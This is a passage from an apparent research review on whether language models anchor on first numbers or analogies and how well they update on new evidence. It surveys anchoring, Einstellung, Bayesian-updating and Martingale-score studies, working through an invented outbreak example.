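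These results support the procedural view more directly than MINT does, because the same model did better under a different procedure. However, GPT-4o is an old model, and it is the only one for which Abaskohi and colleagues report rates of premature commitment. Recall also rose by 3.8 points with GPT-5.4.

Early commitment does not always reduce accuracy, though. Mehta and Datta told a model to commit to a strategy partway through a search, and this made little difference to its accuracy.

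### Prompts about comparison classes and Bayes' rule

Changing the prompt is a simpler way to change the procedure. In *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025) compared 37 prompts with a plain request for a probability. Four models from 2024 answered 100 questions about events that took place after their training. Several prompts contained instructions to reason the way good human forecasters do.

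The table shows how much each prompt changed the Brier score, so negative numbers are improvements. The main analysis, unlike the simpler one, allowed for differences between questions and between models. The models' average scores were between 0.208 and 0.227.

| What the prompt asked for | Main analysis | Simpler analysis |
|---|---|---|
| How many of 100 similar cases would end this way | −0.014 | −0.019 |
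| The historical frequency of similar events first, then an adjustment | −0.011 | −0.016 |
| Several reference classes, weighted by how informative they are | −0.004 | −0.009 |
| How a similar past event unfolded | −0.002 | −0.007 |
| No influence from initial values or assumptions | +0.001 | −0.005 |
| A prior, then an update for each piece of information | +0.030 | +0.025 |
| Five candidate answers, then a choice of the best | +0.033 | +0.028 |

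In the main analysis, only the last two prompts had a statistically significant effect, and both made forecasts worse. The first two counted as improvements only in the simpler analysis. Neither asking for an analogy nor asking for several reference classes made a measurable difference. In a second study, which added the reasoning models o1 and o1-mini, combining the base-rate prompt with step-by-step reasoning also had no effect.

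It is surprising that the Bayesian prompt failed, since Bayes' rule is the standard for good updating. The prompt also produced the most extreme forecasts, on average 19.9 percentage points from 50 per cent, compared with 13.4 for the plain request. It supplied no news, so the models had to draw each "new piece of information" from what they had learned in training, and they may have counted the same information several times. Schoenegger and colleagues suggest that the models imitated the form of a Bayesian calculation without doing the reasoning behind it.

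*Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) compared two ways of updating on the same search results for 80 questions. In one, Gemini 3.1 Pro revised its own probability after each search. In the other, a smaller Gemini model rated from 0 to 10 how typical the results would be if the event were going to happen, and how typical if it were not. A program then turned the ratings into a weight of evidence and applied Bayes' rule. The model's own revisions gave a Brier score of about 0.088 (lower is better). The best version of the explicit calculation gave 0.117, only somewhat better than the starting probabilities, which scored 0.136.

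The arithmetic in the explicit calculation was correct, so the errors probably came from the likelihoods. The best version worked only after Murphy reduced every weight to 35 per cent of its calculated size, which suggests that successive searches returned much of the same evidence. When Murphy asked directly for the ratio of the two likelihoods, the answers were too large and often favoured the wrong hypothesis.

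Murphy's agent also shows that answering early and often can be harmless. At every step, it had to write down a probability, the evidence on each side and the open questions. Keeping this record improved the forecasts of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash and made no clear difference to those of GPT-5.4. A provisional answer recorded with its uncertainties may be easier to revise than a diagnosis given alone.

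Developers still ask for a comparison class at the start. *AlphaBet* (2026) describes a forecasting agent trained by reinforcement learning. Its instructions tell the agent to find a base rate before considering the details and to "anchor your initial estimate there", so that a vivid but unrepresentative story doesn't dominate. This is sensible if the class is good, but for a novel event the class itself may come from the vivid story, as it did when officials thought of 1918.

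### A diagnosis is easier to replace than an analogy

The main objection to this line of evidence is that the models only had to pick another option from a list to change their minds. In MINT, the model could see that list from the start, and it included the correct diagnosis. A reasoner who gives up the comparison with 1918 has no such list. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that multiple-choice diagnosis is narrower than real clinical reasoning.

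Later work also comes to depend on an analogy, as it did in 1976 on the comparison with 1918. A model that has written a long analysis around an analogy would have to revise every part that depends on it, and Lin and colleagues' coding tasks suggest that it would miss some of those parts.

The evidence in MINT also arrived regardless of the model's answers, which is not true for an agent that chooses its own searches. Exam writers design cases to lead to one answer, so the cases are unusually tidy.

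DeepRewind addresses part of the objection, since its agents choose their own searches and build on their conclusions. But it had to give them a record of what each conclusion depended on and a rule for when to abandon one, so their better reports do not show that a model would find and repair the consequences of a bad analogy without such help.

Murphy describes one run in which an agent dropped a comparison class that it had not been given. The question was whether the website WorldAtlas would display the name "Gulf of America" before July 2025. After its first search, the agent noted that attempts to rename places usually fail and put the probability at 0.05. It then learned that President Trump had signed an order and that Google Maps had changed its label, and it raised the probability to 0.65, a move of about 15 decibans. Finally, without any new search result, it lowered the probability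 to 0.28 because the site used fixed map images that somebody would have to redraw. The name did not appear in time.

One run cannot show whether the agent was right to drop the first comparison so quickly. The comparison was also easy to drop, because the agent had made only one search and nothing else depended on the comparison yet.

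## Whether findings about numbers carry over to analogies

The research contains few runs like the one about WorldAtlas, in which a model adopts a comparison class and then drops it. There is far more data from experiments on how a number that appears in the prompt before the question affects a model's answer. If a first analogy affects models in the same way, these experiments show how strongly it will influence later answers. But a reasonable analogy, unlike a random number, is evidence, so the two may affect answers differently.

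### How researchers plant a number

Huang, Bie and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data*, tested 11 models on 100 questions. They planted the numbers in two ways:

- **Comparison first (60 questions).** The model says whether the number of fjords in Norway is higher or lower than 2,500, and then gives its own estimate.
- **Unrelated number (40 questions).** The prompt mentions that a slot machine stopped on 114, and then asks for the weight of a pelican in kilograms.

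For the first kind, they usually asked each question 100 times with a high number and 100 times with a low one, and calculated an anchoring index:

index = (median answer after high number − median answer after low number) ÷ (high number − low number)

An index of 0 means the numbers made no difference, and an index of 1 means the answers ended up as far apart as the numbers. People typically score between 0.4 and 0.6.

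Suppose a model's answer is a weighted average of its own estimate and the number it has just seen, with weight *w* on the number. Its own estimate is the same in both conditions and cancels out, so the index equals *w*. The index measures how much weight the model gives the number, but not how much it should give. The right weight is 0 for a random number and 0.5 for a figure from a source exactly as reliable as the model's own estimate.

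Huang and colleagues counted a comparison question as anchored if the two sets of answers differed significantly and the index was above 0.4. When the number was unrelated to the question, the answers had to change significantly and by more than 20 per cent on average. The table shows eight of the models.

| Model | Average index | Comparison questions anchored | Unrelated-number questions anchored | All questions |
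|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.618 | 47.7% | 67.5% | 57.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.606 | 63.0% | 34.2% | 51.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.463 | 43.3% | 35.0% | 40.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.475 | 48.3% | 20.0% | 37.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.394 | 38.3% | 29.0% | 34.7% |
| GPT-4o | 0.340 | 36.7% | 12.8% | 27.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 0.278 | 31.7% | 15.0% | 25.0% |
| Qwen3 235B (reasoning) | 0.321 | 33.3% | 5.0% | 22.0% |

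The researchers chose questions whose answers the models were unlikely to know, so many answers were guesses. They also measured the size of each change, ignoring its direction. If a model's estimates of a pelican's weight vary widely between attempts, its average change will be large even if the slot machine has little influence. This may partly explain the high figures for the smallest models.

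Other researchers have found anchoring with different methods. In Lou and Sun's *Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models* (2024), planted numbers shifted the answers of GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o in the expected direction in 151 of 162 comparisons. In *Anchors in the Machine* (2025), Valencia-Clavijo repeated the wheel-of-fortune experiment and variations on it with six small open models. He calculated the probability each model gave to every whole percentage from 0 to 100, instead of collecting answers. The average usually moved towards the planted number, but the size of the shift varied widely between models.

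Takenami, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?*, told models acting as sellers to exploit anchoring in price negotiations and found that anchoring influenced models much as it influences people. But an opening price gives a buyer some information about what the seller hopes to get, so some response to it is reasonable.

### What the model already knows

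How much a number in the prompt affects a model's answer depends heavily on what other information the model has. Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, asked the open model gpt-oss-120B about general knowledge and about invented commodities. The median anchoring index was exactly 0 for general knowledge and between 0.90 and 1.01 for the invented quantities, where the model gave back roughly the number in the prompt. Telling the model it was in a study of anchoring did not reduce the effect.

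Bose points out that the second result may not be a bias. Nobody can know anything about an invented commodity, so the number in the prompt is the only clue, and using it is arguably rational. The experiment had no questions that the model could partly answer from its own knowledge. Novel events raise such questions. When a new pandemic begins, for example, a model knows a great deal about past pandemics but little about the new one.

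Models also seem to resist suggestions more when they are confident, whether or not the confidence is justified. Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026), in *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, cite earlier work by two of them in which models could resist a planted number when confident but wrong, while models with low confidence gave way even when accurate. If this carries over to analogies, a model that is confident in its comparison with 1918 will be hard to shift by suggesting another pandemic, even if the comparison is poor.

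### Numbers labelled random

*Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) tested whether models take account of where a number comes from. For each of 50 factual questions, Jhang planted one number that was too high by a factor of 1.5 and one that was too low by the same factor. In one condition, the prompt described the numbers as the output of a random number generator, and in the other as figures from a reliable reference source. A good reasoner would ignore the random numbers and might give some weight to the reference figures.

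Jhang's index uses logarithms, so it compares ratios. Qwen3 8B had an index of about 0.95 for the random numbers. The high number was 2.25 times the low one, and the model's estimates after the high number were roughly 2.15 times those after the low one, so it made almost no allowance for the label. The index for gpt-oss-120b was 0.04, which means its estimates differed by about 3 per cent. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 also had small indices.

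These low scores do not prove that the stronger models discount random numbers. In a pilot, GPT-6.1 Sol and both versions of Gemini 3.8 Flash could already answer so many of the questions correctly that Jhang did not run formal anchoring tests on them. A model that can already answer a question correctly can do so whatever number it is given, even one from a reliable source.

A second experiment by Jhang avoids this problem because its questions had no factual answer. The models judged which of two options was better for someone facing an everyday decision. Some prompts described one option as the current arrangement or the default and explained that this had been decided at random. In others, an independent adviser who had reviewed the person's circumstances recommended that option. Several of the random labels had little effect, while the advice moved the probability by more than five percentage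 points in all six configurations. Models can therefore respond to informed advice and still give little weight to an arbitrary label, at least when told that it is arbitrary. In an ordinary conversation about an outbreak, they are not told that the first analogy was a hasty choice.

Jhang also asked for five weighted estimates instead of one. This lowered Qwen3 8B's index for random numbers from 0.95 to 0.34 but raised gpt-oss-120b's from 0.04 to 0.20. Lin and colleagues found similarly mixed effects when they asked for several hypotheses in their tests of ambiguous requests.

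### Whether reasoning helps

Huang and colleagues concluded that reasoning was the best remedy they found. The two reasoning models in their study had the lowest overall rates of anchoring. The researchers also tried a prompt that told two small models to set out a standard for their thinking before answering. The anchoring rate fell from 34.7 to 24.7 per cent for Llama 3.1 8B but did not improve for Qwen2.5 7B (40.0 per cent before, 40.8 after). Giving the models another turn to refine their answers raised the rates to 38.4 and 48.0 per cent respectively.

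Comparing DeepSeek-R1 with GPT-4o gives weak evidence about reasoning, because the two models differ in many other ways. Unrelated numbers also affected DeepSeek-R1 slightly more often than GPT-4o.

*The Long Road to the Same Answer* (Kraishan, 2026) used a better-controlled design. It paired reasoning models with similar non-reasoning models, and in two of the four model families it switched reasoning on and off in the same model. The questions came from *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues, 2024), and they describe management decisions and cover six biases. In the anchoring questions, the model estimates a quantity on an 11-point percentage scale. In one version of each question, it must first compare that quantity with a given number.

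All seven models moved towards the number, by an average of 16 per cent of the scale, or about 1.6 options. Kraishan found that bias did not reliably fall as the models reasoned more, and reasoning models were no less biased than their counterparts.

But that second comparison pooled all six biases, and only five of the 30 questions were about anchoring. The smallest anchoring effect was in a reasoning model (0.11 for Qwen3) and the largest was in a model that did not reason (0.20 for Claude Haiku 4.5), which is the pattern Huang and colleagues would expect. The models also reasoned only briefly. GPT-5.1 used about 117 tokens whatever budget Kraishan requested, and Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 620 at most. Kraishan's results are good evidence that switching on reasoning does not remove anchoring, but they can't rule out a modest reduction.

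The type of question may explain some of the disagreement. A model can estimate a pelican's weight from other things it knows, so reasoning gives it an alternative to the planted number. It has less to work with when a management scenario contains few facts, and the first days of an outbreak are more like that scenario.

Huang and colleagues also found that the planted number appeared less often in DeepSeek-R1's reasoning on questions where the model was not anchored. They suggest that other information dilutes the number's influence as the reasoning gets longer. An analogy's influence may not weaken in this way, because a model that reasons about an outbreak by comparing it with the 1918 flu pandemic keeps referring back to that pandemic.

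In one prompt, Kraishan told the models to restate every number before answering. Anchoring decreased on all five questions, but by less than a tenth, and the decrease narrowly missed statistical significance. An equivalent for analogies would be to have the model restate its comparison before reading each report. That might make the comparison easier to question, but it could also make the model more attached to it, since models become more confident in their own answers when they can see them.

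### Inside the model

Two groups have looked for the part of a model responsible for anchoring. Huang and colleagues used activation patching on ten questions in Llama 3.1 8B. This method copies internal values from one run of a model into another to find which ones change the answer. The planted number and the words "higher" and "lower" affected the answer only through the layers before the middle of the network, so Huang and colleagues call anchoring shallow.

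Owusu and colleagues studied two Qwen and two Llama models, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They turned 100 estimation questions into multiple-choice ones and began each prompt with a sentence about a slot machine, in which they planted a number. In the control version, they replaced the number with a row of Xs of the same length. The nine answer options included the correct answer and the planted numbers. They measured how much the planted number narrowed the gap between the model's scores for the correct option and the option that matched the number.

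Next, they ranked the model's components, and the connections between them, by their estimated contribution to this change. To check the rankings, they ran the control prompt, kept the values in the highest-ranked parts and replaced everything else with values from the run that contained the number. If the kept parts carry the effect, preserving them should be enough to restore the control result. On a scale where 1 is best, the most reliable method for ranking connections scored between 0.92 and 0.97, while the equivalent method for ranking components scored between 0.60 and 0.71. Anchoring therefore seems to depend more on the connections between components than on a few biased components.

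High and low numbers had their effects in almost exactly the same layers. These were mostly early layers in the Llama models, which fits Huang and colleagues' result, but middle and later layers in the Qwen models, so anchoring is not shallow in every model. The connections that mattered most also changed when developers trained a model to follow instructions.

Both studies traced how a few words in the prompt influenced a single numerical answer, so they don't show what happens inside a model that relies on an analogy. A comparison with the 1918 pandemic affects the expected spread, the death toll, the age of the victims and the advice about vaccines, and the model may have produced it from memory rather than read it in the prompt. The model could therefore process an analogy quite differently.

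### Likeness on the surface and in structure

A model's first analogy, like a person's, may be poor because it rests on surface similarity. Older models seemed to have this weakness. In 2024, Sourati and colleagues found that models recognised analogous stories well when both the surface and the structure matched, but struggled when only the structure did.

*When Models Know More Than They Say* (McGovern, Craig and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on the same collection of stories. Two stories count as analogous if they illustrate the same proverb. In one pair, a business owner looks back on a painful start that made them stronger, and a young presenter in a village earns respect by overcoming repeated obstacles. The model read one story and scored 20 others for how closely they paralleled it. Some of the true matches and some of the wrong candidates resembled the first story on the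 surface, while others did not, so a model could not do well by relying on surface likeness alone.

| Model | Overall ranking score (1 is perfect) | True match ranked above a wrong one |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.82 | 89% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.82 | 89% |
| Llama 3 1B | 0.35 | 49% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.35 | 45% |

The two Llama models did no better than chance (50 per cent in the last column). The frontier models clearly used more than surface likeness. However, these scores combine easy and hard pairs, so they do not show how often surface likeness misled the models.

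McGovern and colleagues also tested whether the small models contained information about analogies that they failed to use. Simple classifiers trained on the models' activations ranked the stories no better than the models did when prompted (about 0.35). On a different task, finding parallel phrases in sermons, the classifiers scored up to 0.93, while the models scored less than 0.2. But the distance between the phrases in the text was enough to score 0.98, so this gap is poor evidence that the models contained unused information about analogies.

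The test gave models a list of candidates, but a model facing a novel event has to produce its own. In people, choosing from a list and retrieving from memory are separate skills, and retrieval is the weaker. A model could pick the Fort Dix outbreak over 1918 from a list as the closer match to a limited transfer from pigs, yet name 1918 first without the list because it comes up so often in writing about influenza. GPT-5.4's preference for the well-known ligand X-Phos over a better but obscure one suggests that this can happen.

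### The familiar answer to an altered problem

In psychology, the Einstellung effect is the tendency to apply a familiar solution to a problem that needs a different one. *MedEinst* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests for it in medical diagnosis with 5,383 pairs of cases covering 49 diseases. The first case in each pair is a typical example of a disease. The second keeps most of the details but replaces the findings that distinguish the disease from its closest rival, so that the rival becomes the correct diagnosis. Doctors who reviewed 1,500 of the pairs judged 96.1 per cent of them valid.

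Chen and colleagues counted how often a model that had diagnosed an original case correctly gave the same diagnosis for the altered version. They tested 17 systems, including general models, medical models and agents. The leading models usually diagnosed the original cases correctly but often wrongly repeated those diagnoses for the altered versions.

A new outbreak could cause the same error. It might look like influenza in nearly every respect except that people fall ill two weeks after exposure, and a model that recognises the overall pattern could miss that this delay rules out influenza. Errors of this kind are stronger evidence about analogies than any of the experiments with planted numbers, because they come from a likeness between cases.

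The rate of such errors is hard to interpret without a baseline, though. The researchers deliberately selected cases in which the two diseases were almost equally probable. A model that chose between them at random would repeat its original diagnosis half the time, even with no bias toward the familiar answer. The leading models were probably not just guessing, since they were highly accurate on the original cases, but some of their errors may reflect the difficulty of telling similar diseases apart.

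The models also received each case separately and in full, so they had no first answer to revise. The study therefore shows how a model might arrive at a poor comparison, but not whether it would abandon one when a later report supplied the decisive finding.

*Is your LLM trapped in a Mental Set?* (2025) reports a similar habit in GPT-4o and two Llama 3.1 models, but on much weaker evidence. The paper argues from the fact that the models needed several steps to solve maths problems accurately, while people can solve the simpler ones in one. Models normally take extra steps when they write out their reasoning, so this does not show that they were stuck on a familiar method.

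Chen and colleagues built an agent to reduce these errors and report that it outperforms existing systems. For each possible diagnosis, the agent lists the findings the disease should produce and lowers the diagnosis's score if they are missing. The same step could have helped in June 1976. Someone who had listed what a repeat of 1918 should look like would have been more likely to count the absence of swine flu from the southern hemisphere as evidence against one.

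### How long an analogy should last

No published experiment appears to have asked a model for an analogy, shown it a series of reports about a novel event, and recorded when the analogy changed. Any claim about whether the findings about numbers apply to analogies therefore rests on argument.

The main reason to think they don't is that some persistence is rational. Suppose that the comparison with 1918 is as informative about the new virus's death rate as four independent reports would be. If all the reports are equally informative, the right weight for the comparison after *k* reports is

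4 ÷ (4 + *k*)

This gives a weight of 0.8 after one report, 0.5 after four and 0.2 after sixteen. A model with a weight of 0.5 after four reports would have the same index as a person influenced by a wheel of fortune, but its weight would be correct. It would show analogical anchoring only if the weight were still 0.5 after sixteen reports.

An analogy is also easier to refute than a number. The figure of 2,500 fjords gives no basis for predictions, so only evidence about the number of fjords can contradict it. The comparison with 1918 implies that the virus will spread between people, appear in other countries and kill young adults, and later reports can contradict any of these predictions. A capable model may notice such a conflict even if it would never question an arbitrary number.

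An analogy can affect how a reasoner interprets the evidence that ought to refute it. Huang and colleagues discuss a psychological theory that explains even numerical anchoring this way. When people consider whether a quantity might be close to some number, they recall facts consistent with that number, and those facts influence their estimate. An analogy should have a stronger effect, because it comes with a set of facts to look for.

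Chen and colleagues' analysis of GPT-5's errors suggests that something similar happens in models. In just over a third of the errors, the model ignored the findings that should have changed its diagnosis. In 43 per cent it mentioned them but did not analyse them enough, and in 22 per cent it explained them away to fit the familiar disease. This last error resembles the claim in 1976 that the virus was "seeding itself", but it was the least common of the three, and GPT-5 is no longer a leading model.

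The size of the numerical effects probably does not carry over to analogies. An index measured with a slot machine is a poor guide to how much weight a model will give an analogy to 1918, because the right weight is different and the model's answer has a different basis. The dependence on available information is more likely to carry over. Models rely most on a planted number when they have little else to go on, and a first analogy should likewise have the most influence early in an event, when reports are few and some reliance on it is justified.

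The experiments apply most directly to numbers that a model derived from an analogy it has since dropped. If a model forecasts a million deaths by comparing an event to the 1918 flu pandemic, that forecast stays in the conversation after the model adopts a milder comparison. The forecast then has no more justification than a number planted in the experiments, and the model may adjust from it when it should make a new estimate.

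## How the tests are built and why their results differ

Existing experiments on simpler kinds of updating disagree, which makes an experiment on analogies harder to design. Akke and colleagues concluded that models overreact to evidence and do not entrench. One of their two statistics came from *Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025), which had used it to conclude that models do entrench. Both groups could be right, because tests of updating differ in ways that can change the result.

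| Study | Standard of comparison | How evidence arrives | Earlier answers visible | Where researchers read the belief | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues | Human crowd | Fresh prompt with a news item | No | Stated answers and token probabilities | Moves too little |
| Igoe and colleagues | Final outcomes | Fresh prompt with all results so far | No | Stated probabilities | Moves too far |
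| Kumaran and colleagues | Bayes' rule | Second message in a conversation | In half the conditions | Token probabilities | Both, depending on the condition |
| Akke and colleagues | Unpredictable updates | A list of results that grows each round | Earlier choices only | A second model's reading of the reasoning | Moves too far |
| He and colleagues | Unpredictable updates | None arrives during the reasoning | Yes | A second model's reading of the reasoning | Entrenched |
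| *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* | Bayes' rule | A game history that grows each round | Earlier moves only | Activations and stated answers | Updates become too small |

### What counts as the right update

By Bayes' rule, the first report in the invented outbreak should lower the probability of influenza from 0.70 to 0.30, so a model that lowers it only to 0.45 has underreacted. But if a crowd of forecasters lowered its estimate only to 0.55, the model has overreacted compared with the crowd. And if the outbreak later spreads like influenza, the model may seem wrong to have lowered its estimate at all.

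Bayes' rule gives the exact size of a correct update, but only when researchers know the likelihoods, which usually means using coins, cards or an adviser with a stated accuracy. For real events, researchers can use a crowd's forecasts as the standard, but nobody knows whether the crowd updates correctly. Atanasov and colleagues' forecasters seemed slightly too cautious by one measure and too volatile by another. Using final outcomes avoids this problem, but one outcome is weak evidence of whether an update was justified, so researchers need hundreds of similar cases. Biology databases contain thousands of settled hypotheses, but events without close precedent are by definition harder to collect.

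Some tests define only the correct direction of an update, not its correct size. *Hearsay or Fact?* (Jhang, 2026) uses everyday inferences, such as concluding from wet ground and open umbrellas that it has rained, then adds a sentence that makes the conclusion more or less likely. News of a nearby water-splashing festival, for example, makes rain less likely. All 15 model configurations moved in the expected direction, with average shifts of 16.1 to 28.9 percentage points. Jhang does not say whether these shifts were too large or too small, because the people who labelled the sentences recorded only a direction.

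### How the question affects the answer

The answer scale alone can make a model look unresponsive to evidence. A model that starts at 100 per cent cannot raise its estimate when it receives supporting evidence. When Jhang asked for five weighted estimates instead of one, the share of answers at the ends of the scale fell in every configuration, by 6.5 to 39.1 percentage points. But in most configurations this also made the updates smaller, by up to 13.7 points, which can also make a model look unresponsive.

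Converting probabilities to decibans has the opposite risk. Near 0 or 100 per cent, a model that only rounds differently from one answer to the next can appear to have updated substantially. A move from 98 to 99 per cent is about 3 decibans, as large as a move from 50 to 67 per cent. Models also tend to use a limited set of numbers. In Igoe and colleagues' test, those that wrote out their probabilities used fewer than 100 distinct values in 13,056 forecasts.

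Wording also affects the results. Models updated less when Jhang introduced the new sentence with "Someone said that" than when the prompt presented it as something the model had learned. The difference was between 2.0 and 8.9 points in 13 of the 15 configurations. Giving hearsay somewhat less weight is reasonable, but it means that two researchers could present the same fact and measure different updates.

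The order of the questions also affects the results. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) reports that models' probabilities changed substantially depending on whether they estimated the likelihoods before or after giving their prior and posterior. In *Ask WhAI* (2025), which simulated medical consultations, a model that had to give a diagnosis and then justify it seemed to become more committed to the diagnosis as it tried to be consistent. In *Query Timing Produces Opposite Positional Biases Between LLMs and Humans*, Cekinmez, Wu and Griffiths compared asking questions while the evidence was being presented with asking only at the end. The timing affected models differently from people, and newer models were more sensitive than older ones to the position of evidence.

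A test can show whether a model's earlier answers make it less likely to revise only if the conversation includes those answers. With fresh prompts, chance variation between separate answers may also make a model seem to change its answers too readily. Kumaran and colleagues used the condition in which the model's earlier answer was hidden and it received no advice as a baseline for this variation.

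A longer test needs a similar control for drift. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) examines the successive answers a model gives when it receives no information beyond its own previous answers, and proposes that its belief should not shift systematically. If a model gradually loses confidence in the comparison with 1918 without new information, it is not responding to evidence.

### Why a rational reasoner cannot expect to change its mind

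The studies by He and by Akke avoid the need for a correct answer by testing whether a model's updates are predictable. Suppose a reasoner gives a hypothesis *H* the probability P(*H*) and is waiting for a report, which could turn out in several ways. The average of its possible posteriors, weighted by how likely each report is, is

Σ P(report) × P(*H* | report) = Σ P(*H* and report) = P(*H*)

The first step follows from the definition of conditional probability. The second holds because exactly one of the possible reports will arrive, so the probabilities of *H* being true together with each report add up to the probability of *H*. The average posterior therefore equals the prior, so the expected change is zero. A sequence with this property is called a martingale.

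In the invented outbreak, the reasoner starts with a 0.70 probability of influenza. There is a 0.23 chance of a report that patients infect others only once they are seriously ill, which would lower the probability to 0.30. There is a 0.77 chance of a report that they infect others earlier, which would raise it to 0.82. The average is

0.23 × 0.30 + 0.77 × 0.82 = 0.70

A small rise is more likely than a large fall, but the two cancel out.

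The Martingale score tests this across many questions. Researchers fit a straight line to the updates:

update = *M* × prior + constant + error

The slope *M* is the score. If *M* is 0.10, the average change for beliefs that start at 0.80 is 0.06 higher than for beliefs that start at 0.20. A positive score means that high probabilities tend to rise and low ones to fall, which is entrenchment. A negative score means that beliefs tend to move away from the extremes, which Akke and colleagues interpret as overreaction.

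A score of zero does not prove that a model updates well, because a model that ignores all evidence never changes its probabilities and also scores zero. A negative score can come from overconfidence at the start rather than overreaction to the evidence. Even with correct updating, the average change is zero only if the starting probabilities are right on average. If a model assigns a probability of 0.90 to claims that are true 60 per cent of the time, good evidence will lower its probabilities on average even if it applies Bayes' rule perfectly.

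### Entrenchment without new evidence

He et al. tested six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1. The models forecast events, judged opinions from the Reddit forum ChangeMyView, and decided whether a conference should accept a paper after reading its abstract and reviews. Another model, usually GPT-4o, read the reasoning and assigned a probability after each step of it.

When the models reasoned alone, 51 of the 54 scores were positive. The averages were 0.037 for forecasting, 0.086 for paper review and 0.103 for ChangeMyView. In a broader analysis that also covered debates between two copies of a model, entrenchment was worst in paper review, so it is clear only that forecasting scored low. A score of 0.037 is small, since a forecast at 0.90 would change by only 0.03 more than one at 0.10. But He and colleagues measured it at each reasoning step, and the effect could build up over many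 steps.

Asking models to consider that they might be wrong barely changed the average score, which was 0.072 with that instruction and 0.075 without it. Debate reduced entrenchment, and 12 of the 18 forecasting scores under debate were negative, though none of the 18 differed significantly from zero. Higher scores were associated with less accurate forecasts, but He and colleagues did not find this relationship in paper review, where acceptance decisions are an unreliable standard.

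All three negative scores for models reasoning alone came from paper review, when the models were told to argue only for the existing belief. This is hard to explain, because that instruction should have produced the most entrenchment. Perhaps the beliefs started so near 0 or 1 that they could hardly become more extreme.

Another weakness is that the judge was told to give its own assessment "as an independent third-party observer" after each step. If a model listed arguments for its first opinion, the judge could have become more convinced of that opinion while the model's confidence stayed the same. Other models and two people gave ratings that agreed well with the judge's, but they had the same instructions, so their agreement does not rule this out.

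A more important difference from Akke and colleagues' study is that no outside evidence arrived while the models reasoned. A model could therefore come to rely more heavily on the comparison with 1918 while reasoning about one report, then drop it too quickly when the next report arrived. A test would have to measure the model's belief before and after each stretch of reasoning to detect both faults.

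### How noise can look like overreaction

A judge that estimates beliefs from text will make errors, and these affect the Martingale score even if they average out to zero. Suppose a rational reasoner assigns probability 0.40 to half of a group of claims and 0.60 to the other half. No evidence arrives, so these beliefs don't change. Each of the judge's estimates is equally likely to be 0.10 too high or 0.10 too low.

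| True belief | First reading | Average second reading | Apparent change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.40 | +0.10 |
| 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.40 | −0.10 |
| 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.60 | +0.10 |
| 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.60 | −0.10 |

The lowest readings rise and the highest ones fall, because extreme readings are more likely to contain an error that made them more extreme. A line through these four points has a slope of −0.5. By this measure, the reasoner overreacts strongly, even though its view has not changed.

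For a rational reasoner and independent errors, the false score is

−(variance of errors) ÷ (variance of true beliefs + variance of errors)

Here both variances are 0.01, which again gives −0.5. Akke and colleagues correct for this by using the reading from one round earlier:

corrected score = covariance(update, previous reading) ÷ covariance(current reading, previous reading)

The error in the previous reading is unrelated to the errors in the two readings that make up the update, so it no longer creates a false slope. In a simulation of a rational reasoner with realistic noise, the score was −0.035 without the correction and 0.002 with it. The correction fails if the errors are related, for example because the judge makes the same mistake each round.

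Independent errors lower the score, so they cannot explain the positive scores that He and colleagues found. They are a bigger concern for studies that report overreaction, but Akke and colleagues still found overreaction after the correction.

### Stated and internal beliefs

Researchers can also look for a belief in a model's activations. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* did this with Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B as they played games with hidden information. In one game, the opponent was one of two types, and each type chose between two actions with known probabilities. If the first type is twice as likely as the second to choose action A, seeing A should double the odds that the opponent is the first type.

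The researchers trained a simple linear formula, called a probe, to predict the hidden information from the model's activations. They also asked the model to state its belief in words. In the early rounds, changes in the internal belief, as measured by the probe, followed Bayes' rule much more closely than changes in the stated one. Both then became less accurate. The correlation between changes in the internal belief and the correct updates fell below half its initial value by round 10 in this game, and by turn 3 in a version of poker and a word game with a secret player.

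In Llama, the internal updates began at about the right size and later became too small. A researcher who tested only the first few rounds could therefore conclude that the model updates well, while a longer test would find underreaction. The Llama study reports this underreaction as a slope that falls below 1, but in the work of Igoe and colleagues a slope below 1 means overreaction, because they put the model's updates on the other axis.

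A probe may not measure what the model believes. The researchers trained it on the correct answers, so it might extract information that the model does not use. A similar formula trained on the game history did little better than chance at identifying the opponent's type, so the probe was not just computing the answer from that history. But when the researchers altered the activations to suggest a different opponent strategy, the models' choices moved in the expected direction in only about 70 per cent of trials, compared with 50 per cent by chance. A model could therefore have internal information that counts against its first analogy and still base its forecasts on that analogy.

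### The same answer with different evidence behind it

Even an accurate measurement of a belief does not show how easily new evidence will change it. Someone who has seen one head in two coin tosses and someone who has seen 20 in 40 might both put the chance of another head at 0.50, but the next few tosses should affect the first person much more. In *Same Answer, Different Future*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured a model's resistance to new evidence as the number of new tosses that would carry as much weight as its existing belief. This number corresponds to the 4 in the earlier formula 4 ÷ (4 + *k*), where the comparison with 1918 carried as much weight as four reports.

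Li and colleagues gave six open models either a full list of 64 tosses or a summary with the number of heads and tails, which contains the same evidence about the coin. They then selected cases in which a model gave nearly the same estimate after either version, and added the same 16 tosses to both. In four models, the estimate moved between 1.6 and 2.2 times as far after the summary as after the list. In Qwen3.8-27B it moved 2.5 times as far after the list, and in Qwen3-32B it moved equally far after both.

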